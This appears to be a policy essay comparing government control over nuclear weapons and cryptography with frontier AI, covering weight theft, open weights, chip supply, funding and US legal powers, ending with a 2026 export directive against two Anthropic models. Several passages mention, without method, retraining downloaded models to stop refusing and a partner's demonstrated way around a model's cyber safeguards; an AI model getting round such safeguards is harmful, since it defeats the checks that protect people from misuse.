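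Nobody can rediscover a set of model weights, because no two training runs produce the same numbers. A rival has to steal them or wait for their owner to publish them. But a copy works as well as the original. Fuchs's documents described a bomb that Soviet engineers still had to spend four years building, but someone who stole a model's weights could run the model the same week on suitable computers. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. In 2024 researchers at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways to steal weights and judged that no lab could yet reliably stop the most capable states from doing so.

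AI companies sell access to their models, which nuclear laboratories did not do with their weapons. Rivals can therefore copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Practical know-how spreads slowest, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Much of it is in people's habits rather than in documents. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that bomb designers rely so heavily on unwritten skill that a generation without practice could partly lose the ability to build a weapon. Britain's experience gives this some support. About two dozen of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet it did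 not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain also spent much less, so missing skills explain only part of the delay.

AI engineers take their know-how with them when they change companies, which they do far more freely than weapon designers could. That know-how is also a target for espionage. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of China. He had copied details of the chips and software that Google uses to train models, but not the weights of a finished model.

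A government has the best chance of protecting model weights and those unpublished results for which a delay of a few months matters, because it has to watch only a few computers and people.

### What open weights put out of reach

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Copies of capable open models, many of them Chinese, are now on private computers around the world. Anyone with a large hard drive can store a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though running it well takes a server most people cannot afford.

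This limits what the NSA's proposed rules could do. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse a customer's request to attack a cipher, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they are strengthening such safeguards. But someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing, usually for a small fraction of the original training cost, and no company sees how it is used afterward. A rule that bound only American labs also would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its next model.

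A government can still contain only the abilities that the best unreleased models have and the best open ones lack. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. If that still holds, a codebreaking ability that appears in a closed American model today could be available for download by the spring, unless it depends on far more computing power than most users have. A secret project could stay ahead of open models, but it would have to keep making new discoveries because the old ones would not stay secret for long.

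## Who pays for the research and owns what it needs

A government that cannot keep an idea secret may still control a field if researchers need something that only the state can provide. This suggests a simple explanation of why the four fields fared so differently. The bomb needed vast factories that no company would have built, so the state absorbed nuclear physics. Cryptographers needed little more than a salary, and their field escaped state control. By that reasoning, frontier AI should escape it too, because private companies pay for almost everything it uses.

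The explanation accounts well for who owns a field's facilities, but less well for who may publish.

### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, try to say which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. They multiply three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

An asset's importance is what it adds to a country's economic or military strength. An externality is a benefit or danger that companies and individual armed services neglect because it falls mostly on others. "Nationalization" here means how much more the effect falls on one country than on its rivals, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, for example, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so presidents need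 not worry about the supply.

The externality can take several forms. Some assets, such as aircraft engines, are so hard to learn to make that a country that falls behind struggles to catch up. Other assets, such as railroads and, in the 1930s, radar, bring benefits too widely spread for any one investor to collect. The German navy developed good radar sets but told the air force nothing about them. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters went up to meet them. Still other assets are supplies that an enemy can cut off, such as the Chilean nitrates that Germany needed for explosives in the First World War.

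Ding and Dafoe discuss radar, computers and chips in these terms. The table extends their reasoning to bomb materials and cryptography.

| Asset | Why a state might treat it as strategic | Who owned it in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Essential for bombs and very hard to make | The government alone, until 1964 |
| Radar | Useful to every armed service, but only if they coordinate | The armed forces bought it from private manufacturers |
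| Early computers | Benefits across the economy and the military | Companies, universities and government users |
| Public-key cryptography | Wide benefits, which rivals share once the mathematics is public | Inventors and universities held patents, which have expired |
| AI chips | Hard to make, widely useful and sold by very few companies | Private companies, for the most part |

All five were important, but the state insisted on owning only one. This is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's theory, which is about what leaders should attend to, not what they will take over. Ding and Dafoe even suggest that nuclear weapons may score low on externality, because states already give these weapons enough attention.

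A state can depend on a private supplier without taking it over, as the case of Avtex, an American textile company, shows. In November 1988 Avtex announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets, and qualifying a substitute would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. Officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal that kept Avtex open.

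### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress. That is about $22 billion in 2008 dollars and roughly $33 billion today. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of US GDP.

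The US government could afford the Manhattan Project during the war. It spent about three times as much on tanks, according to figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. No company could have funded the project itself. General Motors, the largest American manufacturer, had total sales of about $2.4 billion in 1941, and the government was the only possible customer for an atomic bomb. The government paid DuPont its costs plus a fee of one dollar to build the plutonium plant at Hanford.

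Very little of the Manhattan Project's money went to what most people would call research. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge took 63 percent and Hanford 21 percent, while Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, took 4 percent. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the total seems to have gone on construction and other one-time costs. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one.

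### Cornering the uranium

The factories also needed uranium ore, and the Army obtained much of it by luck. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian mining company Union Minière, shipped about 1,200 tons of unusually rich ore from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island. He wanted to keep it from the Germans and perhaps sell it to a higher bidder. After Pearl Harbor an American diplomat asked him for cobalt and ignored his suggestion to buy uranium. The ore stayed in the warehouse until the fall of 1942, when Sengier applied for a licence to send some uranium to Canada and the Army heard about it. According to the National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York*, his company eventually supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium.

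The government bought this ore on commercial terms. A contract in the files of the U.S. Department of Energy gave the government the first right to buy similar ore still stored in the Congo. In return, it promised to recover nearly all the radium in the ore for the seller and to pay $12 for every milligram that was missing.

General Groves then tried to buy up the rest of the world's uranium supply. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for deposits in more than fifty countries, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint body to acquire mining rights. To hide the spending from Congress, the project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In late 1945 Groves reported that the participating countries controlled 97 percent of the world's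 uranium ore.

The figure was accurate only for the deposits he knew about, and uranium turned out to be common enough that a determined country could find some. Soviet geologists found more in Central Asia, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied most of the early ore. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for industrial-scale production.

Control at home was much more complete. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a weapon in a reasonable time. Nobody could sell or move more than trivial amounts of mined uranium without a licence, and the commission could requisition ore if it paid for it. But Congress also told the commission to distribute material for independent research, in amounts too small for a bomb. A university physicist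 could therefore work with government-owned material and still publish the results.

### Money without secrecy

Cryptography, at the other extreme, needed few resources. Clifford Cocks devised his version of RSA in his head, because GCHQ did not let its staff write down their work at home. A civil liberties group could afford even a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA could not hold back the field by denying it resources, because cryptographers could get the little they needed from the National Science Foundation.

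These two cases fit the explanation well, but the others do not. The government paid for wartime radar and most early computer research, yet much of that knowledge became public. Officials often have no reason to demand secrecy in a field they fund. Scientists also sometimes accept secrecy without being paid to, as when fission physicists censored their own papers before the government had put much money into their work.

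A monopoly on supplies partly explains how nuclear physics came under national-security control. Building a bomb required factories, and in 1942 only the federal government could pay for them, so it owned them.

### The private money behind AI

Frontier AI now needs more industrial plant than the bomb did. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier and equivalent to the full cost of the Manhattan Project about every two weeks.

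Their spending comes to about 2.3 percent of American GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The comparison makes AI spending look somewhat larger than it is, because part of the money goes to other countries, to Amazon's warehouses and to ordinary cloud computing, and the companies will use the buildings for years.

The labs also have large revenues of their own. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By October 31 its run-rate revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) was about $81 billion. OpenAI's run-rate revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025 and should be much higher by now.

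Government contracts are tiny by comparison. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even at its maximum value, Anthropic's agreement is worth less than one day of the company's revenue at its October pace. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for a dollar, presumably to win customers who would pay later.

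The table compares some public figures for military spending with $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecasts. The contract figures are maximums, and every figure except the autonomy budget can cover more than one year, so they overstate what the Pentagon spends each year.

| Government money | Amount | Private capital spending per government dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four Pentagon agreements with AI labs | $0.8 billion | About $910 |
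| Those agreements plus the Pentagon's main cloud contract of 2022 | $9.8 billion | About $75 |
| The Pentagon's 2026 budget request for AI and autonomy, mostly drones | $13.4 billion | About $54 |

Intelligence agencies do not publish what they pay the labs. Even if their secret contracts were worth ten times the Pentagon's four agreements, the total would be about 1 percent of the companies' capital spending. No plausible amount of secret spending would change the fact that private money pays for almost all of frontier AI, whereas the government paid for almost all of the Manhattan Project.

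Private money can run out, however. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of its market value in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). About half is due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which the company can pay only if it keeps growing.

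### Chips and fissile material

If the government does not supply the money, it might still control a material that AI needs, most obviously advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Belfield points out that this supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

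The chips are also hard to hide in the numbers a leading training run needs. Belfield, citing forecasts from 2024, writes that such a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. By contrast, the few kilograms of plutonium needed for a bomb fit in a briefcase.

But AI chips have far more users than plutonium did. Hardly anyone outside government and the nuclear industry had a use for plutonium in 1946, so Congress could nationalize it without upsetting many voters or businesses. The kinds of chips that train frontier models also run banks' software, drug research and chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. A state that claimed them all would take over much of the economy's computing and would have to pay for it.

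AI chips also become obsolete far sooner than plutonium decays: half of a stock of plutonium is left after 24,000 years, but a leading chip is out of date within a few years. Stockpiling chips is therefore a poor way to stay ahead, though a country cut off from new ones is soon at a disadvantage. A government can control bombs by controlling plutonium, but controlling the largest data centers gives it control only over how models are made, because someone who steals or downloads a finished model can run it on far fewer chips.

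American control over chips is also less direct than Groves's control over the plants at Oak Ridge. The leading factories are in Taiwan, and the United States influences them mainly through designs, software and manufacturing equipment. American companies had about half of the world market for that equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Ding and Dafoe warned that banning sales to China would shift business to competitors in Europe and Japan, which could shrink the lead the United States was trying to protect.

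Chips can still give governments leverage. Belfield suggests that governments let companies collect large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of how they train models. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The same month the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, largely by converting grants it had already promised. Neither deal gave officials any say over what the labs do with their chips, but both show that the government can bargain with private companies.

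### Land, power and the Genesis Mission

Data centers need land, electricity and permits as well. The federal government owns a lot of land, and in a January 2025 executive order President Biden offered some of it to AI developers who would meet security standards and assess the national-security risks of models they trained there. President Trump revoked that order in July and told agencies to speed up permits. The Energy Department then picked four of its sites for private data centers, including two where the government once enriched uranium, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky.

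The federal government has limited leverage here because most data centers stand on private land. State and local governments approve most of the buildings, and utilities connect them to power. Federal officials have more influence over nuclear power, which several technology companies want. Every commercial reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched* places Oak Ridge at the center of the planned revival of reactors.

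The Energy Department also runs the government's largest civilian AI program, the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where AI models would propose and test ideas. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

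The mission's financing is very different from the Manhattan Project's. Groves built factories that nobody else had, but the Energy Department is joining an industry that has far more equipment than it does. The department announced about $320 million for the mission in December 2025 and signed cooperation agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two computers planned for Oak Ridge come from a $1 billion partnership that combines public and private money, and the partners will share the computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, up from 40 percent in 2019.

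The government has good reasons not to develop technology separately from the commercial market. In the 1980s the Pentagon's weapons used about 400 programming languages and variations, and the department tried to replace them with a new language of its own, Ada. Commercial software advanced much faster, and one official admitted that the department would have done better to choose any existing language. Ding and Dafoe expect the same problem with AI, since most of AI's benefits come from wide use across the economy. A secret national lab cut off from the commercial market could fall behind it.

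Protection from foreign spies may be the one thing the labs need that only a state can supply, as Aschenbrenner argues. On the five-level security scale that Belfield uses, no AI company in 2024 met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A lab that accepts help from intelligence agencies would probably have to accept inspection too. Offering protection therefore gives officials a better way to gain access to the labs than offering money does, at least while the labs are well funded.

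### What private wealth does and doesn't prevent

A valuable lab is expensive to seize. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when its run-rate revenue was about $14 billion. Buying it out at that price would have cost more than ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, and the government would also have had to honor or renegotiate its computing contracts. Rich companies can also use their money to influence politics. Technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, backed a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

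A government can regulate a company without buying it, so the price of a buyout is no obstacle to regulation. By 1964 a civilian industry had grown up around nuclear reactors, and Congress ended the rule that the government must own all their fuel. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the rule "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry." The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) stated that the Atomic Energy Commission kept its existing power to regulate the material and control exports, so utilities could own uranium fuel but still needed permission for almost everything they did with it.

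A large commercial business can even make a lab easier to regulate. The Stanford cryptographers had nothing to sell, so the government could not pressure them by threatening their sales. Anthropic needs to bring in more than $100 billion a year, and an order that kept its best model off the market for several months could endanger the company. When the government restricted its models in June 2026, Anthropic complied at once. The law gave it little choice, but its finances also make a long fight hard to sustain.

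The companies may also need the government's money after all. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for data centers cheaper. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman said the company did not want a guarantee. If investors pull back before the data centers earn back what they cost, some company will probably ask for one, and officials could then set conditions that they lack the money to secure today.

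## What the law allows a government to restrict

American law gives officials several powers over technical information. Some of these cover private work that the government never funded, so officials may be able to give orders to a lab that they can't influence with money. Higher courts have seldom ruled on these powers, partly because the government has often dropped a case or changed its rules before those courts could rule.

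| Tool | What it covers | Does it reach private work? | What courts have done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted Data clause | Nuclear weapons, the materials for them and the use of those materials for power | Yes | One judge enforced it in 1979; no appeals court ruled |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent | No ruling on free speech |
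| Export controls | Goods, software and technical knowledge that go abroad or to foreigners | Yes, unless the material is already public | Upheld many uses, but split over source code |
| Classification by executive order | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | No | Enforced secrecy agreements; refused to stop newspapers in 1971 |
| Defense Production Act | Supplies and services for national defense | Yes | Upheld priority for military orders; no ruling on AI |

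### The hydrogen bomb article

Congress wrote the Restricted Data clause during the spy scare of 1946 and revised it in 1954. The "born secret" doctrine rests on this clause. Under the doctrine, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a government secret. The doctrine also applies in universities, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI rules.

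Only one court has squarely tested it. In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had used published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate. A draft reached the Energy Department, which offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

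Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. The government had given him sworn statements from three cabinet secretaries and from Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

To block the article, Warren had to distinguish it from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971. In that case Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren reasoned that the Pentagon Papers described past events, that the government had given weak reasons for suppressing them, and that no statute had authorized an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did. He also weighed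 the damage to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the chance that he might contribute to nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

The secret lasted less than six months after that. In May a researcher found a report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had released the report by mistake and continued the case. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on September 16, three days after an appeals court had heard the case. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

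The government abandoned the case before the appeals court ruled, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges. The born secret doctrine is still law, but it rests on that one preliminary ruling.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a chatbot that worked out a nuclear weapon design would be producing Restricted Data. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, announced a filter to detect conversations about designing such weapons. But the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so it gives officials no power over research on how to train a model.

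### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any subject, but only when someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office must issue a secrecy order if the head of a defense agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, called this standard subjective and absolute. By then, agency heads had delegated the decision to subordinates, and no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the act violated the First Amendment. No later case has settled the constitutional question.

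The number of secrecy orders in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. It had climbed back to 6,057 by the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures. Most orders seem to cover inventions that belong to the government or its contractors, but inventors with no government connection also receive them, as the cryptographers George Davida and Carl Nicolai did in 1978.

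A secrecy order can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. In September 1970 the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles made by a Michigan company, but the order on the company's patent application remained in force until February 1975. Inventors can ask for compensation, but the House committee heard of only 29 claims since 1945, or roughly one for every thousand orders the main military patent board had requested.

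Inventors can avoid secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act by not seeking a patent. An agency cannot use the act to suppress a training method that no one has described in a patent application, so secrecy orders are a weak tool for restricting frontier labs' trade secrets.

### Source code in court

The arms-export rules of the 1970s required a licence to share technical data on encryption with a foreigner, at home or abroad. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, sent an opinion on these rules to President Carter's science adviser. It concluded that the government could not constitutionally use them to make private scientists get permission before sharing their own cryptographic ideas, because the standards were too vague and a scientist who was refused had no quick way to get a court ruling. The office thought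 that a narrower system with better protections might be constitutional. The opinion did not bind the courts, and the State Department still required licences for encryption software in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, his encryption method. He wanted to release a paper and the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The department said he did need one, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In May 1999, two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed. But the appeals court withdrew their decision to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a binding ruling.

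Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for a course. The Commerce Department told him that he could export his printed textbook freely but needed licences for the programs in electronic form. Ruling on his case in April 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling binds courts in four states. But the judges left the rules in place and sent the case back, saying that a court must also weigh what the code can do.

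Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which nobody can read as an argument. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that machines run, and say the *Bernstein* appeals panel denied it protection. The panel left that question open, so the comparison has less legal support than they suggest. Later cases support them better. Courts have let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software and have upheld limits on files for making untraceable guns, in both cases because of what the software did.

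Export rules are easiest to defend in court when they restrict giving unpublished technical data to foreigners. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the conviction of John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project. He had been sentenced to four years. An AI lab that gives foreign employees access to its model weights is closer to Roth's position than to Bernstein's, although Roth was working on a government contract.

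### Classification and university research

A president can direct agencies to classify information, but only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under President Carter's 1978 order, if private researchers had used no classified information, officials could not classify their results until the government acquired a proprietary interest in them. President Obama's 2009 order also requires government ownership or control. So the White House cannot classify a lab's training methods by executive order alone. Marc Andreessen says officials claimed they could classify the mathematics of AI, but doing so would have required a new law.

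The government can restrict more when researchers have accepted a contract or a clearance. A Pentagon contract can make a lab's results classified, and the lab's employees may also sign secrecy agreements, which courts readily enforce. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review as he had promised. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Court still made him hand over his profits. A researcher who signed a similar agreement to get a clearance would have a much weaker case than Morland had. The clearance rule that the NSA has drafted for codebreaking research could therefore bind researchers long after they left the work.

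President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, gives university research some protection. Officials had feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American campuses, and some had tried to restrict unclassified research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. Otherwise the agency can impose only the limits that statutes provide. Fundamental research means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and the directive expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

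Academic work on machine learning usually fits this definition. Most work at frontier labs does not, because the labs keep the results to themselves. The export rules have a similar exemption for research intended for publication, including research by companies. By choosing commercial secrecy, the labs have given up a protection that universities still have. That protection is not permanent, because any president could revoke the directive.

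### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, lets a president allocate scarce materials, demand information about an industry, and make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. Courts have given the government broad discretion in using these powers. In 1976 an appeals court held that McDonnell Douglas did not owe damages for delivering airliners late if it had been filling military orders for the Vietnam War.

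The act could plausibly give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a lab's models or computing power. It is less clear that an official could use it to make a company alter a model. That uncertainty matters for threats like the one the Pentagon made against Anthropic in early 2026.

Using the Defense Production Act to keep a model off the market would be even harder. Mark and Scher argue that Congress designed the act to secure supplies, not to restrict them. They think a generous reading could let the government make cloud companies serve approved customers first or report large training runs. Advanced chips might count as scarce materials, but model weights would not, because anyone who has them can copy them. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to require reports from AI developers. President Trump revoked the order before anyone challenged this use in court,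 so judges have yet to rule on whether the act allows even this milder step.

### Could Congress make AI research secret?

Mark and Scher examine two policies that a future Congress might adopt. One would require government approval before a company releases a powerful model. The other would classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Their doubts about classification are more persuasive because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

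Mark and Scher see classification as the harder policy to defend. A ban on publishing private research would be a prior restraint, and the government would probably have to meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. When the government sued *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb, the weapon's power was already well known. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had not yet been a comparable demonstration of what AI could do. The codebreaking discoveries of 2026 may have changed this for one narrow subject. A judge would probably be more willing to block publication of a working attack on the encryption that banks use than to uphold a general ban on papers about training methods.

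Licensing a model's release would be easier to defend because it would not have to ban any idea. Courts accept some licensing of speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions, quick access to a judge and proof from the censor that a film is unprotected speech. Other cases require clear licensing standards. A law on AI models could meet all these requirements.

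If a court decided that the safety tests regulate what a model does, regardless of the views it expresses, the government would need only an important reason and a rule substantially related to it. But models mostly produce text, so a rule against instructions for biological weapons might count as a limit on content. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent. Their argument is reasonable for a specific danger such as biological weapons, but they concede that a court might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

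### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

The administration has so far acted without a new statute. President Trump's June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), tells the NSA director to use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model can also work with officials to choose which partners get it next. The section covering these arrangements states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

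On June 12, the department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the letter gave no details of the government's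 concern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged that the order had at least a plausible legal framework but that the facts were unclear.

The Commerce Department's Anthropic directive was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter also barred citizens of friendly countries.

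### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic's customers send questions to the model over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is an export only if it releases the technology, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

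Commerce might argue that customers can copy a model's abilities through its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from it to source code. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

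The House has also given some reason to doubt the government's reading. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Its members seem to have thought that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The department would have a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who can handle the model's weights.

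The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. It argued that using a model is not an export, and that the models and their answers may be informational materials that the president's emergency sanctions powers do not cover. On June 26 the department restored certain trusted partners' access to Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a fragile truce. The withdrawal left the court with much less to decide. The department reserved the right to require licences again, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

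Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A company challenging a future letter would therefore probably have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing system. They finished it in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner listed basic questions that nobody outside could answer, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether a company that takes part can still share its models with foreign governments. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the system.

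People who want the text can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires an agency to justify what it withholds. They might obtain the general terms, but the act exempts confidential business information and anything properly classified. The order requires the NSA's tests to be classified, so the details of how officials judge a model would probably stay secret even if the rest were released.

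The secrecy also makes it hard to check the claim that the system is voluntary. Someone who could read the framework would see whether it sets deadlines, allows appeals, or mentions consequences for a lab that declines.

### Voluntary in law and in practice

The government's description matches the text of the June order. The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to share a model, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it stops short of formal licensing. The service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

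Conner makes the opposite case in more detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said the government had requested this. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Conner argues that a program isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. He works for a think tank that opposes much of what this administration does, but he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

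His description fits what happened in June and July. OpenAI did not need to believe that Commerce would win in court, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best models within hours and get them back only after negotiations. No court had ruled by then.

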